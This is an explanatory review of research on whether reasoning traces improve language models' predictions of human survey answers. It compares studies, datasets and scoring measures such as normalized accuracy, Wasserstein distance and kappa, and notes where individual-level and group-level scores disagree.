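# Do reasoning traces help language models predict human survey answers, and how do traces written with the answer leak it?

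## What does it mean to predict a survey answer well?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Social scientists, pollsters and market researchers use these models to simulate survey respondents. They describe a person to the model, add a survey question, and take the output as a guess at that person's answer. They do this largely because it is cheap. In *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026), one simulated respondent in a study with 63 answers cost between 0.65 and 1.4 US cents, so a researcher can try out wordings or screen hypotheses before paying for a human sample.

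In many of these setups, the model writes out some reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before answering. Traces help models a good deal with mathematics and logic. It is much less clear whether they help predict a particular person's survey answers, and the published results conflict. When researchers train models on traces, the traces are sometimes written by a stronger model that has already seen the person's real answer. These oracle traces may contain information that nobody could get from the question and the description of the person.

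### The task and the data

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the model receives a person's demographic profile, such as their age, gender, education, income and political ideology. If the survey is part of an experiment, the model also receives the condition, meaning the text or image the person saw before answering. It then chooses one answer to a question from a fixed list of options, and the researchers compare that answer with the one the real person chose.

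One of their prompts tells the model to play a survey respondent and reply in the required format, without commentary. The profile describes a woman of 29 with some college or vocational training, in paid work, never married, somewhat liberal, in a household of six, with a cellphone and no landline. She has read a short story about Emily, the daughter of two factory workers, who is about to start at a prestigious private university that will cover whatever her family cannot pay. The model must answer, with a whole number from 1 to 6, how likely the woman would be to recommend history. The profile gives little help in predicting her answer.

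The example comes from SocSci210, a dataset Kolluri and colleagues assembled from 2.9 million answers by 400,491 people in 210 experiments. The experiments all come from Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences, a US National Science Foundation project that runs studies on nationally representative American samples. They include 1,194 conditions and 1,197 outcome questions. An automated agent rebuilt each participant's record from the original data files, and succeeded for 210 of the 321 available studies. Kolluri and colleagues kept only yes-or-no questions and questions with an ordered scale, so the same error formula applies to every question. In their main test, they trained a model on 170 studies and tested it on the other 40.

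The other dataset that recurs in this literature is OpinionQA. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built it for *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* to study whose views a model's own answers resemble. It draws on 15 polls of the American Trends Panel, the Pew Research Center's standing panel of US adults. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions and breaks the answers down by 60 demographic groups. Later researchers turned the data into two rather different kinds of prediction task.

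Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, ask models to predict a group's most common answer. For example, given the label "liberal" and a question about government help for people in need, the model should pick the option that liberals chose most often. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, use the same source to predict the answer of one respondent, described by up to twelve attributes. A good enough model could in principle get every group item right, because a group has exactly one most common answer, barring ties. No model could get every individual's answer right, and we can infer little about a model's performance on one task from its score on the other.

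### Why one profile has many answers

Two people can share every attribute in a profile and still give different answers, because the profile leaves out their upbringing, their friends, and how carefully they read the question. Kolluri and colleagues therefore treat the answer to a given profile, condition and question as a draw from a probability distribution. The dataset records only the draw, so the distribution is unknown.

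How well a person's profile predicts their answer depends on the question. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) used regression to measure how much of the variation in people's answers their recorded characteristics explain. For ratings of texts, such as how toxic or polite a message is, the share was at most 10.6% across the ten datasets they examined. For votes in the 2012 US presidential election, it was about 72%, using profiles that included attitudes and behavior as well as demographics.

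Even votes don't always match what a person's profile suggests. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) looked up the hardest cases in a survey of the 2016 US election. They found a strong Democrat from California who voted for Trump and an extremely conservative strong Republican from Texas who voted for Clinton. They would not expect a model to predict these votes correctly. A model that predicted a Clinton vote from the Texan's profile would be wrong about most people who share it.

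People don't always give the same answer when asked a survey question again. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 Americans the same General Social Survey questions twice, two weeks apart, and their answers matched 79.5% of the time. A model given only a person's demographic profile matched 60.4% of the answers. Predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone would have matched 59.3%.

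The main thing the model lacked was information. When Park and colleagues added the person's answers to other survey questions and a transcript of a two-hour interview, the figure rose to 72.8%, about two thirds of the way from the demographic result to the retest figure. They also trained a different, open-weight model on other participants' answers to the same questions. It reached only 62.2% with demographics alone, and 75.2% with the interviews and surveys. A reasoning trace can help a model make better use of a profile, but it cannot add facts about the person that the profile omits.

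### Scoring individuals and scoring groups

On an ordered scale, missing by one step is a smaller mistake than missing by five. Kolluri and colleagues score individual predictions accordingly:

accuracy = 1 − average of ( |predicted answer − real answer| ÷ (highest option − lowest option) )

On a scale from 1 to 7, a prediction of 5 for someone who answered 4 is off by one sixth of the range and scores 83%. Even guessing uniformly across the scale scores 61.2% on the 40 held-out studies, so differences of two or three points between methods are larger than they look. In *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), 2,058 people repeated a set of experiments and purchase choices after a few weeks, and they reproduced their own answers with an accuracy of 81.72%, measured with the same kind of formula. That figure is only a rough guide to the upper end for SocSci210, because the questions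 differ.

Park et al. and Ma et al. count exact matches, which gives no credit for a near miss. Ahnert et al. report macro-averaged F1, which gives rare answer options as much weight as common ones. Scores on these measures are not directly comparable.

All of them ask about one person at a time. One can also ask whether the predictions for a whole group spread over the options as the human answers do, which is distributional alignment. The most common measure of it here is the Wasserstein distance. Picture the predictions as piles of earth along the scale. The distance is the least work, in earth times distance moved, that would turn them into the piles of human answers. With the options rescaled to run from 0 to 1, one can compute it by going up the scale step by step:

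distance = sum over steps of ( |share of predictions at or below this option − share of human answers at or below it| × gap to the next option )

A distance of zero means the two spreads are identical, and lower is better. Kolluri and colleagues compute the distance for each combination of condition and question, average within each study, and then average across studies. A uniform guess scores 0.203. To gauge how much of the distance is sampling noise, they resampled the human answers and compared the new samples with the originals, which gave a distance of 0.125.

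Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance because it accounts for the order of the options. If every human answers "a great deal", a model that predicts "a fair amount" for everyone is closer than one that predicts "not at all" for everyone, but many standard measures give both models the same score.

Ma and colleagues use Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the predicted and human distributions, measures how far each lies from that average, and takes the mean of the two results. It is zero for identical distributions and, in the units they use, about 0.69 for distributions with no option in common.

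### Ten men with one profile

Kolluri and colleagues illustrate the conflict between the two kinds of score with an example of ten 42-year-old men who respond to the same stimulus. Five answer 0, two answer 1 and three answer 2, but the model's prompt is identical for all ten.

If the model always predicts 1, it is right about two men and off by half the scale for the other eight. Its average error is therefore 0.4, and its accuracy is 1 − 0.4, or 60%. To match the human answers, 50% of the predictions would have to move down by half the scale and 30% would have to move up by half the scale, so the distance is 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.4.

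Now suppose the model knows the true shares and draws each prediction from them. Prediction and answer then differ by one step with probability 0.32 and by the whole scale with probability 0.30. The expected error is 0.16 + 0.30 = 0.46, so accuracy falls to 54%, although the predicted distribution is perfect and the distance is 0. The same arithmetic for the other measures, and for a model that always predicts 0, gives this:

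| Rule | Exact matches | Normalized accuracy | Wasserstein distance | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 0 | 50% | 60% | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| Always predict 1 | 20% | 60% | 0.4 | 0.42 |
| Draw from the true shares | 38% | 54% | 0 | 0 |

So the rule that uses everything there is to know about these men scores lower on normalized accuracy than two rules that give them all the same answer. Kolluri and colleagues found the same effect across the 40 held-out studies. In 30% of cases, a rule that always gives the mean of the response scale was more accurate than one that draws from the real answers. They suspect that some of the accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model they used for comparison, comes from the same effect. Its predictions were more bunched together than the human answers, with a standard deviation of 0.154 against 0.192 on the 0-to-1 scale.

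Suppose the ten men in the table were one man on ten different days. His answers on two random days would agree 38% of the time, but a model that always predicted 0 would be right on half the days. How often people repeat their own answers on a retest is therefore a useful benchmark for a predictor, but not a strict ceiling.

Distributional measures also have a weakness, because shuffling predictions among the people in a group leaves the distance unchanged. Since few participants share a full profile, Kolluri and colleagues have to pool everyone in a condition, and a model could do very well on the pooled comparison without using the profiles. Ma and colleagues tested this with a rule that ignores demographics and draws every answer from the overall distribution for the question. Its Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.0071, close to perfect. They therefore add a third measure, which checks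 whether the predictions for each subgroup depart from the overall pattern in the same direction as the real answers. The rule scored almost exactly zero on this measure.

Which score matters more depends on how the predictions will be used. An experimenter testing whether one message moves opinion more than another compares groups, which is why Kolluri and colleagues put distributional alignment first. Filling in a respondent's missing answer requires individual accuracy.

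### Where reasoning comes in

Reasoning can enter a prediction in three places. The simplest is the prompt. In one version of their prompt, Kolluri and colleagues ask for up to five sentences of reasoning before the answer. Ahnert and colleagues enforce the same order through the output format, which has a reasoning field that the model must fill in before the answer field.

Some models also have a thinking mode, learned in earlier training, in which they write a trace before any reply, whatever the prompt asks for. Ahnert and colleagues ran two Qwen3 models with this mode on and off. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini at a medium thinking setting to simulate respondents.

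The remaining place is training on survey data, for which researchers use three main methods.

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts a model so that it gives a higher probability to example outputs. The example can be the person's answer alone, or a reasoning trace followed by the answer.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) works with pairs of outputs and trains the model to favor one over the other. Kolluri and colleagues pair a person's real answer with a different answer that someone with another profile gave to the same question.
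- In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own trace and answer, usually several times for each question, and training makes the attempts that earn more reward more likely. In the version of Zhang and colleagues the reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

Survey data record people's final positions but not the reasoning behind them. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the central difficulty of training a model to reason about opinions. RLVR doesn't require written traces because it scores only the final answer. SFT on traces requires someone to write them before training, and that writer may already know the answer.

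The methods also optimize for different columns of the table. If SFT uses the ten men's bare answers, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities for the three options match the true shares of 50%, 20% and 30%. A reward for exact matches is highest, on average, when the model always answers 0. Ma and colleagues argue more generally that such a reward pushes a model toward the most frequent human answer and so works against distributional alignment. A change in scores after training on reasoning may therefore come as much from the training objective as from the reasoning.

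## Does asking a model to reason first improve its predictions?

Researchers can separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of training by taking a model that was not trained on survey records and comparing its scores on the same predictions with and without a trace. At least six studies make some version of this comparison. In most of them, reasoning raises or lowers individual accuracy by two points or less. It often has a larger effect, sometimes positive and sometimes negative, on how well predictions match the spread of a group's answers.

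As early as 2023, the Chain-of-Opinion paper found plain reasoning prompts inadequate for predicting survey answers. Its method instead has the model work through steps drawn from a theory of human values.

### Asking for a short trace

Kolluri and colleagues compared direct answers with their five-sentence reasoning prompt on the 40 held-out studies, using three models. One was GPT-4o. The other two were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Meta's Llama 3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B. (The 8B and 14B give the number of parameters in billions, a rough measure of a model's size.)

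| Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoning | Wasserstein distance, direct | Wasserstein distance, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 73.1% | 0.174 | 0.169 |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.3% | 69.8% | 0.219 | 0.174 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.205 | 0.166 |

Accuracy hardly changed, but the distance fell by about a fifth for the two open models and by only 3% for GPT-4o. Each figure comes from a single run, so GPT-4o's small gain could easily be due to chance. The drops for the open models were nine and eight times as large as GPT-4o's, so they are much less likely to be due to chance.

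When the two smaller, open models answered directly, neither beat the 0.203 of a uniform guess. With a trace, both closed about half of the gap between their direct score and the sampling-noise level of 0.125, while GPT-4o closed about a tenth of its gap. All three models ended up within 0.008 of one another, which suggests that the trace mostly corrected a weakness in how the smaller models answered directly.

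The flat accuracy is a slightly better result than it looks, because matching the human spread lowered accuracy by six points in the example of the ten men, while the open models here lost half a point at most. However, the distance can also fall because the average prediction moves closer to the average human answer, and these scores don't separate that from a change in spread.

Kolluri and colleagues also tried giving the models examples instead of asking for reasoning. They looked up the most similar question in their data and added the profiles and answers of five people who had responded to it. This lowered GPT-4o's distance to 0.161, a bigger improvement than reasoning gave. The examples helped the open models less than reasoning did, bringing Llama only to 0.212 and Qwen to 0.196, and they lowered each model's accuracy by at least a point.

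Ahnert and colleagues ran a much larger test of short traces, comparing eight ways of getting an answer from a model across 32 million simulated responses and models from 1B to 70B parameters. Two of the eight differ only in whether they include the reasoning field. The models predicted individual votes in the 2016 US election and the 2017 and 2025 German elections, as well as 500 Americans' answers to seven questions about social and cultural change. Only Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B had a thinking mode.

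Their regressions estimate how much each answer format and each model adds to the score when the rest of the setup stays the same. Subtracting one estimate from another gives the change in macro-averaged F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, that goes with each kind of reasoning:

| Survey | Reasoning field added | Thinking mode, Qwen3 8B | Thinking mode, Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vote, 2016 | −0.010 | 0.000 | −0.045 |
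| German vote, 2017 | −0.023 | −0.030 | −0.058 |
| German vote, 2025 | −0.022 | −0.021 | −0.031 |
| US attitudes, 2021 | +0.037 | +0.028 | +0.036 |

Reasoning always improved predictions of attitudes but never of votes. The pattern is suggestive, but the attitude results come from a single survey with seven questions. Ahnert and colleagues also tested each format and model against a common baseline, not against its counterpart without reasoning, so they did not test whether the differences in the table are statistically significant.

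Some of the losses in the thinking columns may come from invalid answers rather than worse guesses. These scores count an invalid answer as wrong, and the thinking models often gave invalid answers when the format relied on the probabilities of single words. Ahnert and colleagues ran another regression that pooled all four surveys and dropped every setup with more than 10% invalid answers. In that regression, thinking did slightly better on individual predictions, by 0.19 standard deviations for the 8B model and 0.06 for the 32B model. Invalid answers should affect the reasoning-field column less, because both formats it compares restrict the model to valid options.

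To measure accuracy for groups, Ahnert and colleagues split respondents by each profile attribute, such as gender or state, and compared predicted and real answers within each subgroup. For votes, they used the total variation distance, the share of predictions that would have to change to match the human shares. The reasoning field lowered this distance by about 0.03 in both German elections and raised it by 0.016 in the American one. For the attitude questions, it lowered the Wasserstein distance by 0.022.

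Thinking mode gave less consistent results. It brought the 8B model closer to the human distributions in three of the four surveys, but moved the 32B model further away in all three elections, by as much as 0.08 in the 2025 German election. Ahnert and colleagues conclude that reasoning does not consistently improve alignment and sometimes worsens it.

Across the four surveys, the best format for matching groups' answers was to have the model write a probability for each option instead of choosing one, with no reasoning trace requested. This also takes far less computing time, since the thinking models needed orders of magnitude more than a model that simply picks an option.

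### Thinking modes and richer profiles

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the same two Qwen3 models on *SocioBench*, a benchmark made from the International Social Survey Programme, which runs the same questionnaires in dozens of countries. Most of their tests used a version with 5,000 respondents, 500 for each of ten topics such as religion, health care and social inequality. The profiles are much fuller than those of Kolluri and colleagues, with more than 40 attributes, including the party a person voted for and how often they attend religious services. The score is the share of predictions that exactly match the respondent's answer, and random guessing gets 22.1%.

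Thinking mode raised the average from 33.97% to 34.48% for the 8B model and from 34.77% to 35.66% for the 32B model. These gains are small but probably real. Wang and colleagues checked how stable their averages were by running another model on samples two and four times as large, and its average shifted by only 0.11 points. By comparison, going from the 7B to the 72B version of Qwen2.5, the previous generation, added almost four points.

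The effect varied by topic. For the 8B model, thinking added 2.7 points on family and gender roles and subtracted 2.1 points on citizenship. The 32B model gained on nine of the ten topics, though by less than a quarter of a point on three of those. The single-topic figures are less stable than the averages, since one moved by 1.3 points in the check with larger samples.

Wang and colleagues separately compared asking for the option alone with asking for the option and a justification of six to ten sentences. Dropping the justification raised accuracy from 34.48% to 34.87% for the 8B model and from 35.66% to 36.36% for the 32B model. They suggest that the justification may add overhead or bias the response.

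These two comparisons share a condition. The scores with thinking mode are identical, topic by topic, to the scores with a justification, and the standard prompt asks for a justification. So the models seem to have written a justification throughout the thinking-mode comparison and used thinking mode throughout the justification comparison. The benchmark has no result for a model that does neither, so it shows that a second piece of reasoning adds little to the first, but not how much the first adds.

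In one sample output, Qwen3 32B had to predict how important a 69-year-old retired Lithuanian woman thinks it is always to vote in elections, on a scale from 1 to 3. The trace starts with her vote in the last election, interpreted as a sign that she values participation. It then covers her schooling, Orthodox faith, former union membership and party, but these change little in the model's reasoning, and it predicts 3. The prediction is based mostly on her having voted, which a model could take into account without writing anything down.

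The benchmark's main results also include DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that DeepSeek trained on reasoning traces from its R1 model, mostly for tasks such as mathematics. It had the highest average score of any model in the benchmark, 38.52%, but the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B scored nearly as high, at 38.41%.

If a trace mainly helps a model use the information it has been given, it should help more when the profile contains more. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) can be used to check this because it tested profiles of five sizes. The study predicted how 500 participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has interviewed the same households repeatedly since 1984, answered 183 questions. The smallest profile held 38 demographic items, and the largest added the person's answers to 728 other questions. The model received each profile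 either as a prose summary or as a record of questions and answers.

They ran all of these combinations with and without thinking on three open-weight models: Qwen 3 30B, Google's Gemma 4 26B and Mistral's Ministral 3 14B. In May 2026 these were among the best open models that could run on a single graphics processor.

Accuracy, which gives partial credit for near misses on ordered scales, barely changed. The only statistically significant change was a gain of 1.6 points for Ministral 3. But Kinzinger and Hartmann also measured whether the predictions ranked people correctly. For each question with ordered or numerical answers, they correlated the predicted answers with the real ones across participants, then averaged over questions. A model that predicts the same answer for everyone scores zero on this measure, however accurate it is.

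| Model | Correlation change with thinking | p-value | Running time compared with direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | +0.073 | 0.0003 | 21 times |
| Gemma 4 | +0.036 | 0.014 | 5 times |
| Ministral 3 | −0.015 | 0.22 | 3 times |

For two of the three models, thinking made the predictions better at telling people apart but did not bring them closer to the real answers on average. With Qwen 3 and the prose summaries, thinking raised the correlation at all five profile sizes but lowered accuracy at all five, by 1.3 to 2.5 points.

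The gain from thinking was larger with fuller profiles, although it did not grow smoothly. With demographics alone, thinking raised the correlation by an average of 0.01 across the three models and two formats. The average gain was between 0.03 and 0.04 at the three intermediate profile sizes and about 0.05 with the full profile, where all six combinations of model and format improved. The small gain from demographics alone may help explain the weak individual results of Kolluri and colleagues, whose models had only demographics to reason about.

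Only Gemma 4 used the same weights for direct answers and for reasoning. For Qwen 3 and Ministral 3, Kinzinger and Hartmann compared separate versions that the companies had trained for each, so the largest gain in the study could partly reflect other differences in training. The p-values were also calculated as if the ten combinations for each model were independent, but they involve the same people and questions, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

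Thinking also changed how much the predictions varied between people. Gemma 4 showed the clearest movement toward human variation among the three models, with the standard deviation of its predictions rising from 83% to 93% of the human standard deviation.

Adding information to the profile improved predictions more than adding reasoning did. Going from the smallest profile to the largest raised the correlation by 0.22 on average and accuracy by 5.2 points. The full record of questions and answers also costs money to process, since it takes almost 15,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per person. But a researcher who has the data and a limited budget would do better to add answers to the profile before turning on the thinking mode.

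### Matching groups

Two further studies look only at whole groups, and they come to opposite recommendations.

*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an unpublished Korean experiment from 2010, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. In the experiment, 52 people in their twenties imagined shopping for instant noodles under 12 promotions, such as a coupon or a free gift for one of three brands, and said whether they would buy, which brand, and how many packs. Ten models received profiles of these people and answered the same questions under three instructions: give only the answer, reason freely first, or reason first in a prescribed structure.

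| Instruction | Correlation with human pattern across promotions | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.759 | 0.264 |
| Free reasoning | 0.722 | 0.286 |
| Structured reasoning | 0.692 | 0.290 |

Both measures got worse with more prescribed reasoning. Moon and colleagues suspect that a trace commits the model to one justification and so narrows the range of its answers. They recommend having the model answer directly to reproduce the variety in a population.

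The result is less solid than the orderly decline makes it look. The figures are averages over all ten models and all three kinds of question. Moon and colleagues describe the design as fully crossed, meaning that they ran every instruction with every profile format, so the average over the three instructions should equal the average over the two formats. But the divergence averages 0.280 over the instructions and 0.260 over the formats, so some runs must be missing from one set of averages or count for more in it. This gap of 0.020 is nearly as large as the effect of reasoning, which is 0.026.

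The profile format also mattered more than the reasoning. Presenting the same facts as a list of labels and values instead of as prose improved the divergence by 0.046. With or without traces, no model matched the human distributions for the number of packs as well as a rule that ignored the promotion and always gave the overall distribution of human answers. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, was more than twice as far from the human distributions as this rule.

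Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, recommends reasoning prompts instead, but tested a different task. The models answered 143 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's values and beliefs, without a profile of a person to imitate. Libovický then compared their answers with those of whole national populations, treating each conversation with a model as one respondent. The results concern how closely a model's default answers resemble a country's, so they are only indirect evidence about predicting what a described person would say.

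The four models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Libovický ran each with two ways of choosing words. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next word, so a model gives the same answer every time. Sampling draws the next word at random according to the model's probabilities, so answers vary between conversations. The main measure was the squared difference between the average model answer and the average human answer on each question, with all scales running from 0 to 1. For the American data it came out as follows, with lower values better:

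| Model | Sampling, direct | Sampling, reasoning | Greedy, direct | Greedy, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.073 | 0.059 | 0.098 | 0.088 |
| Mistral | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.094 | 0.188 |
| EuroLLM | 0.059 | 0.125 | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.074 | 0.062 | 0.082 | 0.199 |

With sampling, reasoning helped three of the four models but made the predictions of EuroLLM, a model for European languages, twice as bad. With greedy decoding, it helped two models and badly hurt the other two. On the same measure, the United States and Britain differ by 0.009, and Germany and Iran by 0.069. Mistral's best result is about as close to American opinion as some Western countries are to each other, but its worst is further from American opinion than any two countries in the comparison are from each other.

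The pattern for sampling was the same when measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares full distributions. The divergence fell from 2.99 to 1.47 for Llama 3 and from 0.77 to 0.26 for Mistral, fell slightly for Qwen 2.5, and rose for EuroLLM.

Libovický also tested whether the models' answers to different questions correlate with one another as human answers do. For example, people who want a larger role for religion in society may also tend to hold certain views about family life. Libovický computed the correlations between all pairs of questions for each model and each population, then measured the distance between the model's correlations and the population's. Between human populations, this distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95.

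Mistral moved further away with reasoning, from 1.17 to 1.62, even though its answers to the individual questions became much more like the American ones. Its answers were too tightly linked, as if every simulated respondent held more consistent views than real people do. EuroLLM also moved further away, Llama 3 hardly changed, and Qwen 2.5 improved from 2.13 to 1.25. A trace can therefore improve the distribution for each question while making the simulated population as a whole less realistic. The other five studies would not have detected this because they score each question separately.

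### What about current frontier models?

None of the six studies isolates the effect of reasoning in a current frontier model. GPT-4o dates from 2024. Moon and colleagues included GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, but they averaged the reasoning results for these two with those of eight other models. For models with a built-in thinking mode, an instruction to give only the answer may not turn off the built-in reasoning, so the comparison may be between answers that follow one reasoning trace and answers that follow two. Kinzinger and Hartmann left out closed models because the license for the German data doesn't allow their use.

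It is hard to extrapolate from the models that researchers have tested. GPT-4o gained the least from reasoning in Kolluri and colleagues' experiments, which might mean that stronger models have less to gain. But in Wang and colleagues' tests, the larger Qwen3 model gained slightly more from thinking than the smaller one, and in Ahnert and colleagues' tests, the larger model lost more from it when predicting votes.

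| Study | Prediction target | Individual result with reasoning | Distributional result with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolluri and colleagues | A person's answers in 40 unfamiliar experiments | Accuracy changed by −0.5 to +0.2 points | Clearly closer for two open models, barely for GPT-4o |
| Ahnert and colleagues, reasoning field | A person's vote or attitudes | Slightly worse on votes, better on attitudes | Closer in three of four surveys |
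| Ahnert and colleagues, thinking mode | A person's vote or attitudes | Level or worse on votes, better on attitudes; slightly better overall without the setups that gave many invalid answers | 8B closer in three of four surveys; 32B further away in three of four |
| Wang and colleagues, thinking mode | A person's answers on ten social topics | Accuracy up 0.5 and 0.9 points | No measure |
| Wang and colleagues, written justification | A person's answers on ten social topics | Accuracy down 0.4 and 0.7 points | No measure |
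| Kinzinger and Hartmann | A German panel member's answers | Accuracy nearly flat; correlation up for two of three models | Spread closer to the human one, most clearly for Gemma 4 |
| Moon and colleagues | Noodle purchases under 12 promotions | No measure | Further away, on average over ten models |
| Libovický | A country's answers, without profiles | No measure | With sampling, closer for three of four models |

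## Why do studies of reasoning and survey prediction disagree?

Studies disagree for at least four reasons. Reasoning can narrow or widen the spread of a model's answers, depending partly on how varied its direct answers are. Scores on some measures improve with a wider spread even when the errors grow. Models trained to reason on mathematics and code handle human disagreement differently from chat models prompted to reason. Some "direct" answers already include reasoning, although this probably distorts results less for surveys than for mathematics.

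### How a trace changes the spread

When a model reasons before answering, its answer depends on which trace it happens to write. If x is the profile and question, r is a trace and a is an answer, the probability of each answer is

P(a | x) = sum over traces r of P(r | x) × P(a | r, x)

P(r | x) is the probability that the model writes trace r, and P(a | r, x) is the probability that it then gives answer a.

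Suppose each trace leads to a single option with certainty. The predicted share for an option is then the share of traces that lead to it, so the spread of the predictions depends only on how varied the traces are. Of the ten 42-year-old men in the earlier example, 50% answered 0, 20% answered 1 and 30% answered 2. The table compares what a model would predict for them if 80% of its traces led to 0, 15% to 1 and 5% to 2 with what it would predict if its traces were as varied as the men.

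| Traces | Predicted shares of 0, 1 and 2 | Standard deviation (0-to-1 scale) | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| As varied as the men's answers | 50%, 20%, 30% | 0.44 | 0 |
| Mostly alike | 80%, 15%, 5% | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Mostly alike, temperature 0.5 | 96.2%, 3.4%, 0.4% | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Mostly alike, greedy decoding | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 0.40 |
| Mostly alike, but less decisive | 59%, 23%, 18% | 0.39 | 0.11 |

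The temperature setting controls how random a model's choices are. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which makes the most likely choice even more likely. Models apply temperature to each word rather than to whole traces, so real figures would differ, but a lower temperature generally makes traces more alike. In the last row, each trace gives 70% to its favored option and 15% to each of the others, and this change alone brings the prediction much closer to the men's real answers.

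Estimating an average from a single trace is also risky because no other traces can outweigh a bad one. Greedy decoding gives only one trace per question, while sampling can give several. This may be why reasoning helped Mistral and Qwen 2.5 with sampling but hurt them with greedy decoding in Libovický's tests, although EuroLLM showed the opposite pattern.

The best evidence on how strongly real traces push a model toward one answer comes from a task other than survey prediction. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) tested models that grade other models' outputs. Their grades varied less after a trace than without one. When the models scored outputs one at a time, the average grade was more accurate without a trace in 30 of 40 comparisons.

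*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two factors in the formula by swapping traces between models, on tasks where human annotators disagree. The trace accounted for 99% of the variation in how accurate the final answer was, but the model reading it accounted for over 80% of the variation in how well the options were ranked. So a trace largely determines which option comes first and has much less influence on the order of the rest. Traces improved the match with the human distribution overall, which would be surprising if they removed all the model's remaining uncertainty.

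Moon and colleagues suspect that narrowing explains their noodle results. But their traces were background notes on the shopper, and they instructed the model not to name a brand or quantity in those notes.

### When reasoning widens the spread

Direct answers can vary even less than answers given after reasoning, so the formula doesn't imply that reasoning narrows the spread. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), when asked to draw numbers evenly from 1 to 100 with its thinking mode off, Qwen3 produced only the number 42. Even fairly similar traces could add variety to answers like that. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which tested factual recall, asking Google's Gemma 3 models to reason seemed mainly to make their answers more varied.

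Kinzinger and Hartmann also found that thinking widened the spread, most clearly for Gemma 4, but they measured how much predictions vary between people. The formula describes repeated answers for one profile. The variance of the predictions for a whole group is the sum of two parts:

group variance = average variance within a profile + variance of the profile averages

A trace that makes more use of the profile could make each person's prediction more definite, which shrinks the first part, and make different people's predictions less alike, which increases the second. This may be why thinking can widen the spread when profiles are rich. When many people share a short profile, the second part adds less to the spread.

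Turning off thinking may not restore variety that a model lost in training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that suppressing the traces of models trained to think did not make their final answers more diverse. Comparing the same model with thinking on and off could therefore show little change in the spread of answers, even if training had narrowed it in both modes.

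Some narrowing occurs with any method, because predicting each person's most likely answer from limited information pulls predictions toward the common answers. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), the variance of the language models' predictions was 67% to 85% of the human variance, compared with 72% for a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees. Low variance after reasoning is therefore weak evidence against reasoning unless answers given without reasoning vary more.

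### Measures that reward a wider spread

A change can improve a score for individual predictions while worsening the match with the group's answers. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, show this with prompt changes other than reasoning. They had GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash predict how 340 people in the 2022 General Social Survey answered two questions about vaccines, using profiles that gave each person's sex, age, education, income, religion and party.

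Six prompts put the party first, in the middle or last, in either a casual or a formal style. The casual prompts described the person in sentences and told the model to answer as them. The formal prompts presented a survey record with labeled fields.

Their main score for individuals was quadratic-weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared error expected if predictions and answers were unrelated)

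The expected error is the variance of the real answers, plus the variance of the predictions, plus the squared difference between their averages. Spreading the predictions out therefore raises the expected error, so kappa can rise even if the actual error also rises. For example, an actual error of 0.50 and an expected error of 0.80 give a kappa of 0.375. If spreading the predictions out raises these errors to 0.55 and 1.00, kappa rises to 0.45.

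This happened with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a question about confidence in the federal government's oversight of COVID-19 vaccine safety. Averaged over the three party positions, the formal style raised kappa by 0.046 but also raised the average squared error by 0.017. The Wasserstein distance between the predictions and the real answers grew by 0.036 on the question's three-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.008 to 0.066). For the other two models, the formal style brought the predictions closer to the real distribution. If one team had reported only kappa and another only the distance, they would have disagreed about whether the formal style helped Claude.

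The conflict appeared in only some comparisons. Kappa rose in 23 of 24, although only seven of the gains remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Squared error also rose in eight of those 23. Most of the clear changes in distance were improvements, and the two clear increases both came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the oversight question.

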